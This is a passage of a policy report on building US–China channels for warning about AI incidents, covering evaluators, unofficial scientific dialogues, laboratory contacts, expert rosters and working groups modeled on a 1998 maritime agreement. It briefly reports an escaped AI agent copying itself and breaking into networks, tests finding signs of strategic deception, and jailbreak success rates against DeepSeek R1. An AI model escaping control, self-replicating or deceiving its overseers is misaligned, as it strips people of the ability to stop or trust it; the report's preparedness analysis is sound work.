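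Meanwhile, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish a larger body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed, according to Nemko Digital's *29 Nations Sign Pact Establishing Global AI Cooperation Body* (2026). Its purpose is global governance and standards, so it does not obviously replace a network of testers.

China could still take part without joining the network. Its evaluators could apply the network's published guidance to an openly released model and publish their results alongside the network's. Knight and Singer suggest that UK AISI could talk to each power separately. Britain is well placed to do so, but it put its name to the Kimi K3 assessment with CAISI, so Chinese officials may not regard it as neutral.

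### Who evaluates models in China

CAISI's nearest Chinese counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which, according to Knight and Singer, links bodies such as Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large state-backed research institute. Another counterpart, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and also tests AI models.

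In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory published the best-known Chinese tests of extreme risks. According to Knight and Singer, it evaluated 18 large language models in seven risk areas, found biological and chemical risks in most of them, and saw warning signs that several would engage in strategic deception. These findings resemble those of leading American developers, so the two sides would have results to compare. But the tested models date from mid-2025, and Chinese models have improved quickly since then. Knight and Singer also believe that China still lacks the technical infrastructure the United States has for measuring catastrophic risks, partly because its regulators long focused on politically sensitive content.

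None of these bodies clearly speaks for the Chinese government. Knight and Singer recommend the association's experts for talks because they are connected to government but outside it. A researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory could explain a test result to an American, and perhaps get a message to an official by the next morning, but might not have the authority to accept a warning on Beijing's behalf. An institute under a ministry can reach an official more directly, but its ministry may not be in charge of the channel.

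Chinese experts generally support exchanges on evaluation. The aisafetychina newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposed technical exchanges on safety testing and "joint or parallel scenario exercises". Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants mutual exchange on evaluation methods and red-teaming, but says China would not accept being drawn into frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". If Cai is right, an American offer to share a finished template would probably fail. The network's guidance could meet the same objection, since it builds on a NIST document. A jointly written protocol would take longer but be more likely to last.

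### When evaluators also keep score

CAISI also publishes critical evaluations of Chinese models, including some safety results. Knight and Singer cite US government research that found DeepSeek's R1-0528 accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models did. Standard methods of getting round safeguards worked on it 94 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for similar American systems. These findings are useful to anyone who uses the model, in China or elsewhere.

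Other results have more to do with competition. When CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, it reported how heavily the model censored its answers in Chinese, and that in its first month users had downloaded it only a tenth as often as DeepSeek R1. It later judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the best American models by about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026). DeepSeek's estimate was three to six months, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes. Each figure serves the interests of the side that produced it, but the two teams may simply have chosen different tests, and evaluators who trusted each other could find out.

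Political pressure in Washington could expand this part of CAISI's work. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese model release, according to a Chinese translation on the news site Huxiu. The translation's editors described the proposal as part of a campaign to suppress China. The assessment of Kimi K3 took seven days and still relied on a single public test for the model's overall cyber score, so an assessment done in three days would probably be less thorough.

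On 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that treats Chinese models as a security threat comparable to Huawei's telecommunications equipment. It concludes that the security properties of Chinese models can differ from those of other models in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect". That is a fair technical argument for better tests, which would be useful to discuss with Chinese evaluators, but the report makes it politically harder for American officials to contact them.

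A Chinese evaluator who answers a question from CAISI may reasonably wonder whether the answer will appear in CAISI's next publication. The two governments could agree to keep anything learned in the exchange out of published evaluations, and to tell a developer about a dangerous weakness before announcing it. Assigning separate teams to the exchange and the published evaluations would also help, although this would be difficult for an agency with $10 million a year.

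### What evaluators would need in an emergency

Evaluators meet the requirement of technical fluency more easily than any other officials. An evaluator told that an escaped agent was copying itself would see the urgency at once. But someone who tests models in a simulated network may know little about running a real hospital's computers, so evaluators would still need the victim's own security staff on the call.

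They do worse on the other two tests. Evaluators work on research and publication schedules, and nothing in CAISI's or the Chinese bodies' published work suggests that a foreign counterpart could reach them at night. CAISI can only make recommendations, and China's best-known testers are outside the government. Between allies, working together regularly makes up for some of this. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* provides for secondments and shared computing, so staff on each side know whom to call. Rivals are unlikely to share staff or computing in this way.

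Three changes would make evaluators useful in an emergency, whether or not CAISI hosts the incident channel:

- A written mandate would name the evaluators on each side who may discuss an incident with the other country, and list the facts they may release without asking.
- A duty roster would ensure that one of them is always on call. Keeping a specialist at a desk at all hours takes at least five people, because a week has 168 hours and a working week about 40. Ten people taking turns with a telephone would be on call one week in ten and could keep their normal jobs.
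- A link to the foreign ministry, or to whichever office receives official messages, would let the duty officer wake the evaluator and let the evaluator's questions go back with the government's authority.

American evaluators could fill part of their roster with specialists who had met Chinese evaluators at unofficial technical talks. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) recommends that US national laboratories, including the Cooperative Monitoring Center at Sandia, help arrange such talks. Beijing would first have to choose which of its testers belongs on the roster.

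## Contacts among laboratory researchers and academics

Most of the people who could explain a runaway AI system work outside government. According to Kimmel, the key expertise in both countries is in AI companies, universities, safety organizations and think tanks. Some of these people already meet their counterparts in the rival country. In unofficial dialogues, researchers, executives and former officials spend a few days together and usually sign a statement at the end. In academic collaboration, scientists write papers and reports together, visit each other's departments and attend the same workshops. A professor may do both, but dialogues give access to people who influence companies and governments, while collaboration mainly gives researchers shared knowledge and language.

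### Why laboratories matter in an emergency

A company that runs an AI agent usually has the only full record of what the agent did. It can also stop the agent by cancelling its access keys or shutting down the model behind it. The Frontier Model Forum expects a developer's own technical, legal and security staff to lead the response to an incident, with outside investigators and government agencies in support. If the agent in Chan's Shanghai hospital were running on an American company's servers, one engineer in California could end the intrusion within minutes, but officials in Washington would first have to find that engineer.

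How much an engineer can help depends on where the model runs. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so their developers have no logs of how downloaded copies are used and cannot shut them down. If an agent built on Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke into an American port's computers, Moonshot's staff could describe how the model tends to behave, but they would probably not know who was running it. American callers should therefore expect less help from a Chinese laboratory than Chinese callers could expect from an American one. An American developer would be in the same position as Moonshot if thieves were running a stolen copy of its model.

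Open models can also help the victim. Tsinghua CISS cites reports that an open-source model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI helped to contain OpenAI's escaped system at Hugging Face in July. This required no contact in China because the model was available to download. Stopping an agent at its source still requires reaching someone at the developer.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

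Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization, counts 12 unofficial dialogues on the subject between China and the West, according to Kimmel. The best documented is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four scientists convened the first meeting in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organizes the meetings and takes no money from AI companies, according to IDAIS. Local partners help host the meetings, and in 2025 these included Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds its own models.

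The group met five times between October 2023 and April 2026, for about two weeks in total. Some contact continues between meetings. In March 2026 the Forum's head, Fynn Heide, led a delegation to Beijing to meet Yao and his colleagues, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

Each meeting produces a statement, and the signatures on the first four show how few laboratory staff take part.

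| Meeting | Main subject of the statement | Signatories | From organizations that build large models | From American AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinating research and governance | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines for AI development | 24 | 5 | 0 |
| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety as a global public good | 32 | 6 | 1 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception and loss of control | 32 | 4 | 1 |

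Model builders supplied only 16 of the 107 signatures, even counting the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that also releases models. Fourteen came from people at Chinese organizations, and the other two were both from Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic. Nobody from OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek or Moonshot signed. The signature lists slightly understate attendance, because Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, took part in the Shanghai meeting without signing.

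Participants' rank matters as well as their number, because a researcher can explain an agent's behaviour but the head of a company can order a shutdown. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing statement, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese company StepFun, signed the Shanghai one. No American AI executive of similar rank signed any of the four statements. A Chinese official who wanted to reach OpenAI's leaders through this dialogue would need an introduction from a professor or a competitor.

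The statements have increasingly addressed emergencies. In Venice, the scientists proposed emergency-preparedness agreements and institutions through which countries could coordinate on AI risks. The signatories of the London statement of April 2026, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints in English and Chinese, warned that people with very few resources would have some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They asked governments and companies to share signs of AI-enabled attacks, and called arrangements between the leading AI jurisdictions "essential".

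A month later, Trump and Xi agreed to open an AI dialogue with a similar aim. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, credits unofficial dialogues with having informed earlier official negotiations. The London meeting's influence on the 2026 agreement is hard to establish because Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos ten days before the meeting, and the announcement could have worried the scientists and both governments independently.

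The evidence that the scientists have access to Chinese officials is better. After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, they presented their statements to senior officials in person, and IDAIS's organizers say the officials in Beijing responded with enthusiasm. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed three of the four statements. In February 2026 she urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference, according to aisafetychina. The organizers describe no comparable meeting with senior American officials.

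### What laboratory staff may say

A laboratory researcher who gets a message from a Chinese acquaintance is seldom free to answer it. Employment contracts require secrecy, and any logs the researcher shares may contain customers' data. Under competition law, rival companies that exchange information about their products may look like a cartel. American export rules can treat a technical explanation to a foreigner as an export. China also had new controls on AI exports by late October 2026, although Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* does not expect them to end the release of open-weight models. Staff at a state-backed institute would probably also need permission to discuss an incident with an American, given the suspicion that Freeman and McFarland describe.

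These rules restrict replies far more than tips. Someone who writes "an agent using your model is in our hospital network, at this address" reveals nothing about anybody's technology. Someone who replies "yes, it is ours, and this is how to stop it" admits fault, exposes the company to lawsuits and may reveal a weakness in the model. So a private contact in a laboratory is much more useful for receiving a warning than for sending one.

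Companies could make use of this at little cost. A standing rule could allow any employee to accept a tip from abroad, pass it to the security team at once and tell the sender only that the team has it. The tip would help with the step that failed most badly in 2026, when OpenAI did not notice what its own agents were doing. In the earlier illustration, about 20 per cent of warnings arrived when the laboratory noticed three incidents in ten. Suppose that private tips alert the laboratory to two incidents in ten, independently of its own monitoring. It then learns of

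1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44

or 44 per cent of incidents, and with the later steps unchanged about 29 per cent of warnings arrive. The gain would be smaller in practice if foreigners tended to spot the same conspicuous incidents that the laboratory would have found anyway.

### Warnings between companies

The main arrangement for warnings between AI developers includes no Chinese company. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks, and the Forum has tested it among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats to them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use what they learn only to make AI safer and more secure. The Forum set up legal and technical safeguards to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. It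 says the agreement improved members' safety and security in the first year, but gives no examples.

No public agreement lets an American and a Chinese developer warn each other in this way. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early access programme for Claude Mythos, included no Chinese institution. Even within the United States, the Forum's arrangement covered only six companies, and Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, was not one of them.

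The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* suggests that industry consortia either admit Chinese companies to existing discussions or set up separate ones with them, particularly on content provenance (ways of showing where a text or image came from). Separate discussions seem more realistic because the Forum's members exchange prompts that defeat safeguards. If a Chinese company joined, its American rivals would be giving it the means to misuse their models. American accusations of model copying in September 2026 also make even an innocent exchange with the accused companies awkward.

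A warning arrangement could be much narrower than the Forum's agreement. Each company would give the others the address of a security team staffed day and night, and promise that a person would open any message marked as an AI incident. The arrangement would include no information about models and need little legal work. Companies on both sides have an incentive to join, because an unfamiliar agent in a company's network may belong to a competitor.

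The promise would still need testing. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that companies worldwide had kept their Seoul safety commitments unevenly, and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled theirs. DeepSeek was missing from the second round of China's domestic commitments. It develops some of the most widely used Chinese models, so an arrangement without it would leave a large gap, though an American company that found a DeepSeek-based agent in its systems could still ask other Chinese developers for help.

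### Shared reports and what goes into them

Academic collaboration produces public documents. The Singapore Consensus is the clearest case, since scientists from rival countries and companies agreed on its text. The first version, in 2025, drew on more than 100 experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, a post on the OECD's AI website. The second, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and followed a two-day conference that Singapore's government organized in May 2026. Five of the 14 members of the steering committee work at Chinese institutions, and one of the three lead writers works for Concordia AI.

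Laboratory staff play a larger part here than in IDAIS. The contributors include six people from American-owned companies (two from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft) and four from Chinese ones (one each from Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei). That makes 24 possible pairs across the two groups, but nobody has published how many of those pairs have spoken. A contributor may have only commented on a draft by email, and two days are not long enough for 100 people to get to know each other. All of them took part as individuals, so none had committed an employer to anything.

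The same people also tend to take part in different initiatives. Of the 32 people who signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai in 2025, 14 contributed to the Singapore report in 2026. Concordia AI's 12 dialogues therefore probably reach far fewer people than 12 separate groups would. Repeated meetings help build trust, because someone who has often argued with a colleague can more easily judge whether a strange message from them is sincere. They do less to widen the range of contacts, and in an emergency it matters whether anyone in the group knows someone at the company concerned.

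Such meetings are cheaper to hold alongside regular conferences. The 2025 IDAIS meeting in Shanghai ended the day before the World AI Conference opened there. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* describes the conference as a hub for workshops, policy dialogues and side events. Concordia AI ran a safety forum there again in July 2026, with Bengio and Zhou Bowen among the speakers.

Shared reports also influence how governments' advisers discuss the risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science chaired by Bengio, has contributors from Concordia AI and from Western universities. Tsinghua CISS organizes a proposed agenda for the official US–China dialogue around the report's three categories (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk), which American officials who know the report would recognize. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading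 foreign policy think tank in Beijing, cited the report in May 2026 when it argued that managing AI's risks had become a global issue.

The Singapore report goes into more detail about what an emergency would involve. Its companion volume sets out ten principles for AI agents, including traceable identity (people can tell whose agent it is), auditability (they can check afterwards what it did) and interruptibility (they can stop it while it is running). A contributor in Beijing who learned that an agent was "not interruptible" would know what had failed and what to ask next.

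### Topics that rivals can work on

Bucknall and colleagues assess which areas of research rivals can safely share by asking whether cooperation would advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or create other opportunities for harm. They consider verification and shared protocols suitable. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system without having to trust whoever makes it, and shared protocols are agreed procedures for work such as testing. The Oxford Martin Initiative would add technical standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing. Casper and Mindermann argue more generally that research on managing AI's risks often serves everyone's interests, at least when it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property.

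The safe topics are not always the ones that would help in an emergency. Applying the test used by Bucknall and colleagues to some of the Singapore priorities gives roughly this result:

| Research topic | What cooperation might give away | Use in an AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying agents and tracing their actions | Little, because the method must be public to work | High, since it shows whose agent it is |
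| Stopping agents while they run | Some details of a company's systems | High |
| Verifying claims about a system | Little | High, since it makes a denial easier to believe |
| Marking the origin of text and images | Little | Low, except against forged messages |
| Retraining open models for harm, to see how dangerous they become | A recipe for misuse | Moderate |

Identifying AI agents looks like the best topic for joint papers. Both countries would benefit, the results could be public, and if agents carried reliable identities, a Chinese hospital could find out within minutes which developer to call. Criminals would strip out the identity, so the method would help mostly with accidents.

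Chinese officials' priorities also limit which proposals the researchers can usefully take home. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* judged in the summer that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to gain traction with Chinese authorities, and that work against cyber, biological and chemical misuse had better prospects. That assessment may already be out of date. Concordia AI reported in September that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to the risk of loss of control, and the Communist Party's theory journal discussed it in November. Researchers who had been working on the subject since the 2025 IDAIS meeting would have been ready when official interest grew.

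### When the same statement says two things

Shared language is the most valuable product of these exchanges, but it is less reliable than it appears. The London statement warns about "non-state actors", a term explained differently in its English and Chinese versions. A footnote to the English original says the term includes individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and ability to misuse AI. The official Chinese translation defines it as actors without government authorization, driven by motives such as ideology or profit.

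The definitions agree about an ordinary criminal gang. They differ over a private hacking company that works for a ministry, because it is non-governmental but authorized. An American reader could count such a company as a non-state actor, while a Chinese reader would not. Bessent said the purpose of the official dialogue is to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The difference could therefore matter in the first hours of an incident, when one side asks whether the attackers are "non-state" and the other answers yes.

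The numbers also differ, with trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake in the English text and hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese. Experienced scientists had weeks to check a short document they cared about and still missed these errors. A duty officer translating a warning at 3 a.m. will make worse ones. People who have worked on texts in both languages are useful in an emergency partly because they know where such errors tend to appear.

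### What is left between meetings

Participants leave a meeting with a few acquaintances, some common vocabulary and one another's private contact details, which can be enough to begin passing on a message. In 2020, private participants in Track 2 talks helped alert American defence officials to Beijing's fears without being told to.

Knowing each other personally does not oblige researchers to reply. A professor may be asleep, on a plane or worried about answering, and no one will hold the professor responsible for an unread message. Contact details also go out of date when a researcher changes company, and the researcher may then be unable to reach the former employer's security team. Most of these contacts are therefore not reliably reachable, however well the participants get on.

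Laboratory researchers and academics also lack authority, though this is clearer in the United States than in China. Zhou Bowen regularly takes part in international exchanges and chairs an official Chinese group on AI safety and security. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the group's vice-chairs come from China's national computer emergency response team, a police research institute, a security evaluation centre and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The vice-chair from the Academy, Wei Kai, signed the 2025 IDAIS statement. Either man could introduce an American scientist he knows to the people who respond to cyberattacks on China.

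A Chinese scientist has no equally short route to the US government. The Singapore report's contributors include staff of government bodies in Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and Singapore, as well as the EU's AI Office and the Chinese academy, but nobody from a US government body. The American participants are mainly professors, company staff and members of non-profits. An American participant who received an urgent warning from a Chinese colleague would have to work out which part of the US government to call.

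### A standing list of experts

A standing list would connect these people to an official desk. Each government would choose its own experts in advance and give the desk their telephone numbers. When a warning arrived, the duty officer would call someone on the list and ask them to explain it. Asia Society's "expertise-authority gap" would be narrower during that call, because the officer would have the authority and the expert would understand the message. Kimmel wants governments to draw on outside knowledge while keeping the decisions for themselves, and the list would let them do that.

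In the easier arrangement, experts advise only their own government. An American specialist, for example, would advise the American desk, which would then write to Beijing. This needs no agreement with the other side, so either government could start immediately. In the more ambitious arrangement, an American and a Chinese expert who already know each other would talk directly, with an official from each desk on the line. This would be faster and more candid, but both governments would have to trust the experts not to say too much, and the experts would face more trouble at home.

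A list also makes it easier to find someone awake. If each expert has a 40 per cent chance of answering a night call within half an hour, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of five answers is

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92

With ten experts, the chance that at least one answers is more than 99 per cent. During a quarrel, however, the chances are no longer independent, because one instruction from Beijing could silence all ten Chinese experts. A longer list makes it more likely that someone is awake, but it doesn't protect against such an instruction. The experts should therefore support, not replace, an official desk with its own authority to acknowledge messages.

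The appointment letter matters more than the number of experts on the list. It should specify what the expert may discuss, who must be on the call, and that the government, not the expert, is responsible for what the desk decides. An expert without such a letter has to improvise, and a cautious one will refuse.

University researchers and former evaluators would suit the list best. Developers' staff should be on a separate company list, since they could not impartially investigate their own employer's system. US national laboratories, which Camp and Bachman want to involve in unofficial talks, already work for the government and could supply scientists used to handling secrets. In China, the China AI Safety and Development Association could nominate people.

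### The risk to the experts at home

An expert who helps in a crisis could get into trouble for it afterwards. In China, a scholar known to speak to an American government desk might be accused of being under foreign influence, an accusation officials also fear. A 2023 revision of the counter-espionage law widened the definition of spying to cover documents and data bearing on national security, which could plausibly include a description of an AI model's weakness. In the United States, the Justice Department's China Initiative prosecuted researchers over links with China between 2018 and 2022, and several of the cases collapsed. A researcher who remembers those cases may not want a record of night-time calls with Beijing, even authorized ones. The removal of Collin Burns from CAISI in 2026 shows that an association with a single company can be damaging too.

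Cai Cuihong of Fudan University raised a broader objection in May 2026, warning that AI security should not become a reason for treating scientific exchange and the movement of talent as security matters. A government list of scientists could do that. Colleagues might assume that anyone on it reports to the authorities, and stop having the frank conversations that made that person useful. The Safe AI Forum refuses company money, which protects participants from a similar suspicion that they speak for a sponsor.

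Governments could reduce some of this risk by announcing that a list exists without publishing the names, and by giving the other side a name only when a call begins. An official should also join every call and keep a record, so that an expert who is later accused can show what was said and who approved it. Experts should be free to leave the list without giving a reason. People who organize unofficial dialogues, such as Heide, should probably stay off it, since their value lies in being able to invite anyone.

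Chinese experts would carry more of the risk than American ones and have less chance of challenging an accusation in court. It therefore makes sense to start with the home-advice version. Direct calls could come later, for a few people approved by both governments who had already worked together on something harmless, such as a joint paper on identifying AI agents.

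## Standing technical working groups with named contacts

A standing list gives a duty officer someone to call, but the experts on it may never have worked with the other country's specialists. A standing technical working group would give them that experience by having the same people meet on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Most members would be evaluators and other technical officials, with a few diplomats to link the group to the leaders of the official dialogue.

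### How a standing group works

The group starts with a mandate in which both governments set out its subject and what members may do without asking permission. For a group on AI incidents, the mandate might let members agree on definitions, compare accounts of past incidents and acknowledge warnings. Ministers would still make decisions about blame and any promise to restrict a model.

A fixed calendar makes it harder for the group to lapse. If the members set the date of the next meeting before they go home, a government that wants to stop has to cancel it. The Geneva talks could lapse without either government cancelling a meeting.

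Each seat needs a named member and a named deputy whom the other side has also met. Suppose that each has a one in four chance of leaving within a year. If the departures are independent, the chance that both leave in the same year is

0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.06

or about 6 per cent. A new president or a purge can remove both at once, though, so a political appointee should have a career official as deputy.

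The agenda should be narrow enough for specialists to finish something. Kimmel suggests starting with a working group on one or two subjects. To find out which, he asked seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China and six people from unofficial AI safety dialogues to rate twelve topics for importance and chance of progress. The former officials saw a better than even chance of progress on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about almost every topic. When Kimmel combined the ratings, misuse of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons ranked near the top, as did risks from non-state actors. The poll had only 13 respondents, mostly Kimmel's own contacts, so it is little more than a guide to what former negotiators worry about.

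In April 2024, before the Geneva meeting, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024) published a proposal for a US–China working group on standards for testing AI. The group would have dealt mostly with civilian uses, on the theory that leaving security out would make the talks more candid. That was reasonable then, but since the 2026 break-ins it has been harder to discuss civilian AI agents without discussing security.

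Subgroups let a working group divide its work by expertise, since people who understand hacking seldom know much about pathogens. A subgroup of four or five can also meet by video between the main sessions.

Only this format includes a review after an incident. Suppose that an American AI agent has spent a night in the Shanghai hospital's network. A few weeks later, the specialists compare their logs and find that the first message arrived promptly, but that a translator turned "contained" into "deleted", and the hospital reconnected its machines too early. They can choose a better word and change the procedure without settling who was at fault for the agent.

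### The maritime agreement of 1998

The best American–Chinese example of such a group deals with ships and aircraft. The U.S. Department of Defense and China's Ministry of National Defense signed *Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* in Beijing on 19 January 1998. Officials now call it the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. Its nine short articles require the two militaries to do little more than talk.

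Under the agreement, delegations meet once a year for two or three days, with each country hosting in turn. An admiral or general leads each delegation, which includes civilians from the defence and foreign ministries as well as officers who work at sea. Working groups of experts study the questions the annual meeting gives them and report back to it. Either side may ask for a special meeting about a particular concern, but the other has to agree. At the end of the annual meeting, the two delegation leaders sign a summary in English and Chinese, which they may release, while everything else stays private.

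The signed summary would be worth copying for AI, since Bessent has repeatedly described more than Beijing confirmed after their meetings.

The meetings have been less regular than the agreement intended.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | A three-day virtual session fails to take place |
| December 2021 | Three-day virtual meeting |
| August 2022 | Suspension after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan |
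| April 2024 | Meetings resume in Honolulu |
| November 2024 | Working group and annual session in Qingdao |
| April and November 2025 | Two working-level meetings |
| May and November 2026 | Working group in Honolulu, then working group and annual session in Shanghai |

The suspension lasted about 20 months, a third of the five years to November 2026. Since April 2024 the two sides have met twice a year, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The agreement requires three months' written notice to withdraw, but this did not prevent a sudden break in 2022, when Beijing stopped attending without withdrawing. The agreement stayed in force while the meetings were suspended.

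The 2020 failure was smaller but exposed a weakness in the design. The head of the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, Admiral Phil Davidson, said that the Chinese military had not turned up, and urged it to treat the talks as "an operational safety dialogue". The Chinese navy said that the Americans had tried to go ahead without an agreed agenda, as Zhou reported in the South China Morning Post. Its spokesman blamed the US side "entirely", according to China Daily (2020). Outsiders cannot tell who was right, because the preparations were private. Either way, the agreement requires consensus on the agenda, so a dispute over the agenda can stop the talks. An AI group could avoid this with a permanent first item that needs nobody's consent, such as incidents since the last meeting.

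Political disputes have come up in the meetings that did happen. In December 2021 the Chinese side used the talks to urge the United States to stop sending ships and aircraft to the South China Sea, according to the South China Morning Post. After the November 2025 meeting the Chinese navy criticised American patrols, but it also said the two sides had gone through typical encounters between their forces, to help front-line crews behave more safely (Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*). Such disputes seem acceptable if the technical discussion still takes place. An AI group that spent its first morning on chip controls would still benefit from an afternoon on escaped agents.

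The meetings' value is hard to judge. Colonel Ian Francis, who led the American side in April 2024, called the agreement his command's "primary means" of discussing safety at sea and in the air directly with the Chinese military, according to VOV World's *US, China resume negotiations on operational safety*. Critics cited in the Vietnamese publication Nghiencuubiendong's *US-China Maritime Military Consultative Agreement (MMCA) 2024* (2024) doubt that it achieves much, because its commitments are not binding and either side can drop them when political relations change. The agreement did not prevent the collision near Hainan three years after it was signed, or speed up Beijing's reply. Any collisions it may have prevented would have left little public trace.

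The agreement was never a crisis contact. It provides for no duty officer and sets no deadline for replies, and a special meeting must first be arranged through military attachés. Sessions are about six months apart, so an incident at a random time would wait about three months on average for the next one. The agreement does provide a group of officers who have gone over similar cases together. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) describes the May session as "discussions between operators", which is roughly what an AI group would want from its engineers. An AI group would need the same habit of going over cases together, as well as a separate contact desk staffed around the clock.

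### The proposed AI Risk and Incident Dialogue

Godek and Elmgren modeled their September 2026 proposal for a US–China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue on the maritime agreement. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain talks about shared risks if the meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic value in them. Those conditions did not keep the maritime talks going in 2022, though they may have helped them restart.

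The dialogue's four functions (shared definitions, routine exchange of information, notification procedures and reviews after incidents) would support one another. Reviewing an incident, for example, is the quickest way to find out that a definition does not work. A group that insists on finishing its definitions first could spend years without a notification procedure. A provisional list of three or four clear cases, such as stolen model weights or an AI agent still active abroad, would let the procedure start while specialists argue about the rest.

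China already has its own text to draw on for definitions, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which its cybersecurity standards committee issued in September 2025 under the guidance of the CAC. The framework grades risks and covers misuse for cyberattacks and weapons as well as loss of control. Asia Society calls it a natural reference document for the two governments. Starting from the Chinese and American documents together would also address Cai Cuihong's objection to frameworks written only in Washington. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, she says a reciprocal relationship should include mutual exchange on incident reporting.

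A coordinating group would oversee the subgroups. Appointed representatives would lead it, as in the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, the annual cabinet-level talks of the Obama period. Each subgroup would have its own lead agencies and include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. The two governments would introduce the structure in phases.

Including industry is the most unusual feature. A developer's engineer can say at once whether a proposed procedure would work on a real system. But rival companies would be sitting with two governments, one of which may be accusing some of those companies of copying the others' models. Bringing in company staff for particular items would be easier than making them permanent members.

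The choice of lead agencies depends on the subject, and Asia Society's account of the two bureaucracies gives an idea of who is available. For weapons misuse, the US Department of Energy has the longest experience, because its nuclear security agency and national laboratories have run classified tests of Anthropic's models since April 2024. For cyberattacks, several US agencies are competing for the lead, and China has the CAC, the police ministry and the national computer emergency team. For loss of control, CAISI and Chinese testers such as Shanghai AI Laboratory have the expertise.

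Asia Society's analysts think nuclear, biological and similar risks may be the easiest place to start, which matches Kimmel's poll. They consider cyber especially sensitive, because Washington accuses China of breaking into American infrastructure and copying American models. The emergencies of 2026, however, were break-ins. A group that began with the easier subject would build good habits but would have no procedure for the most likely emergency call. The sensible compromise is to start both subgroups at once and limit the cyber one to accidents, where the only question is how to stop an agent that nobody meant to send.

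### A notification channel with three tiers

Karson Elmgren also co-wrote the channel proposal with Clarissa Koh, and both papers come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, so their agreement is not independent support. The papers cover different parts of the problem. Godek and Elmgren describe the body that writes and repairs the procedures, while Elmgren and Koh describe the route a message takes. If the official dialogue becomes permanent, Elmgren and Koh would place the channel inside it or beside it.

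The design principles draw on experience with nuclear weapons, cybersecurity and public health. Only the two countries would take part at first, because a third party would bring its own agenda and slow coordination. Regular exchanges outside emergencies would keep the channel in working order. Participation would be voluntary and give neither side an advantage. Both governments would formally recognise the channel, provide for its renewal, and give it lasting staff and funding. More subjects or countries could be added later.

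Formal recognition is the most debatable principle. It gives officials permission to use the channel and makes its budget easier to defend, but it also makes the channel more prominent and therefore more tempting to suspend. To limit that prominence, leaders could approve the channel once and leave renewals to officials.

Karson and Koh would use three tiers to decide when and how the two sides use the channel. In one illustrative version, near misses and minor intrusions would wait for a monthly call between the named specialists. A theft of model weights would require written notice the same day. An agent still active in the other country's hospitals would require an immediate message and a conversation between specialists that stays open until the agent has stopped.

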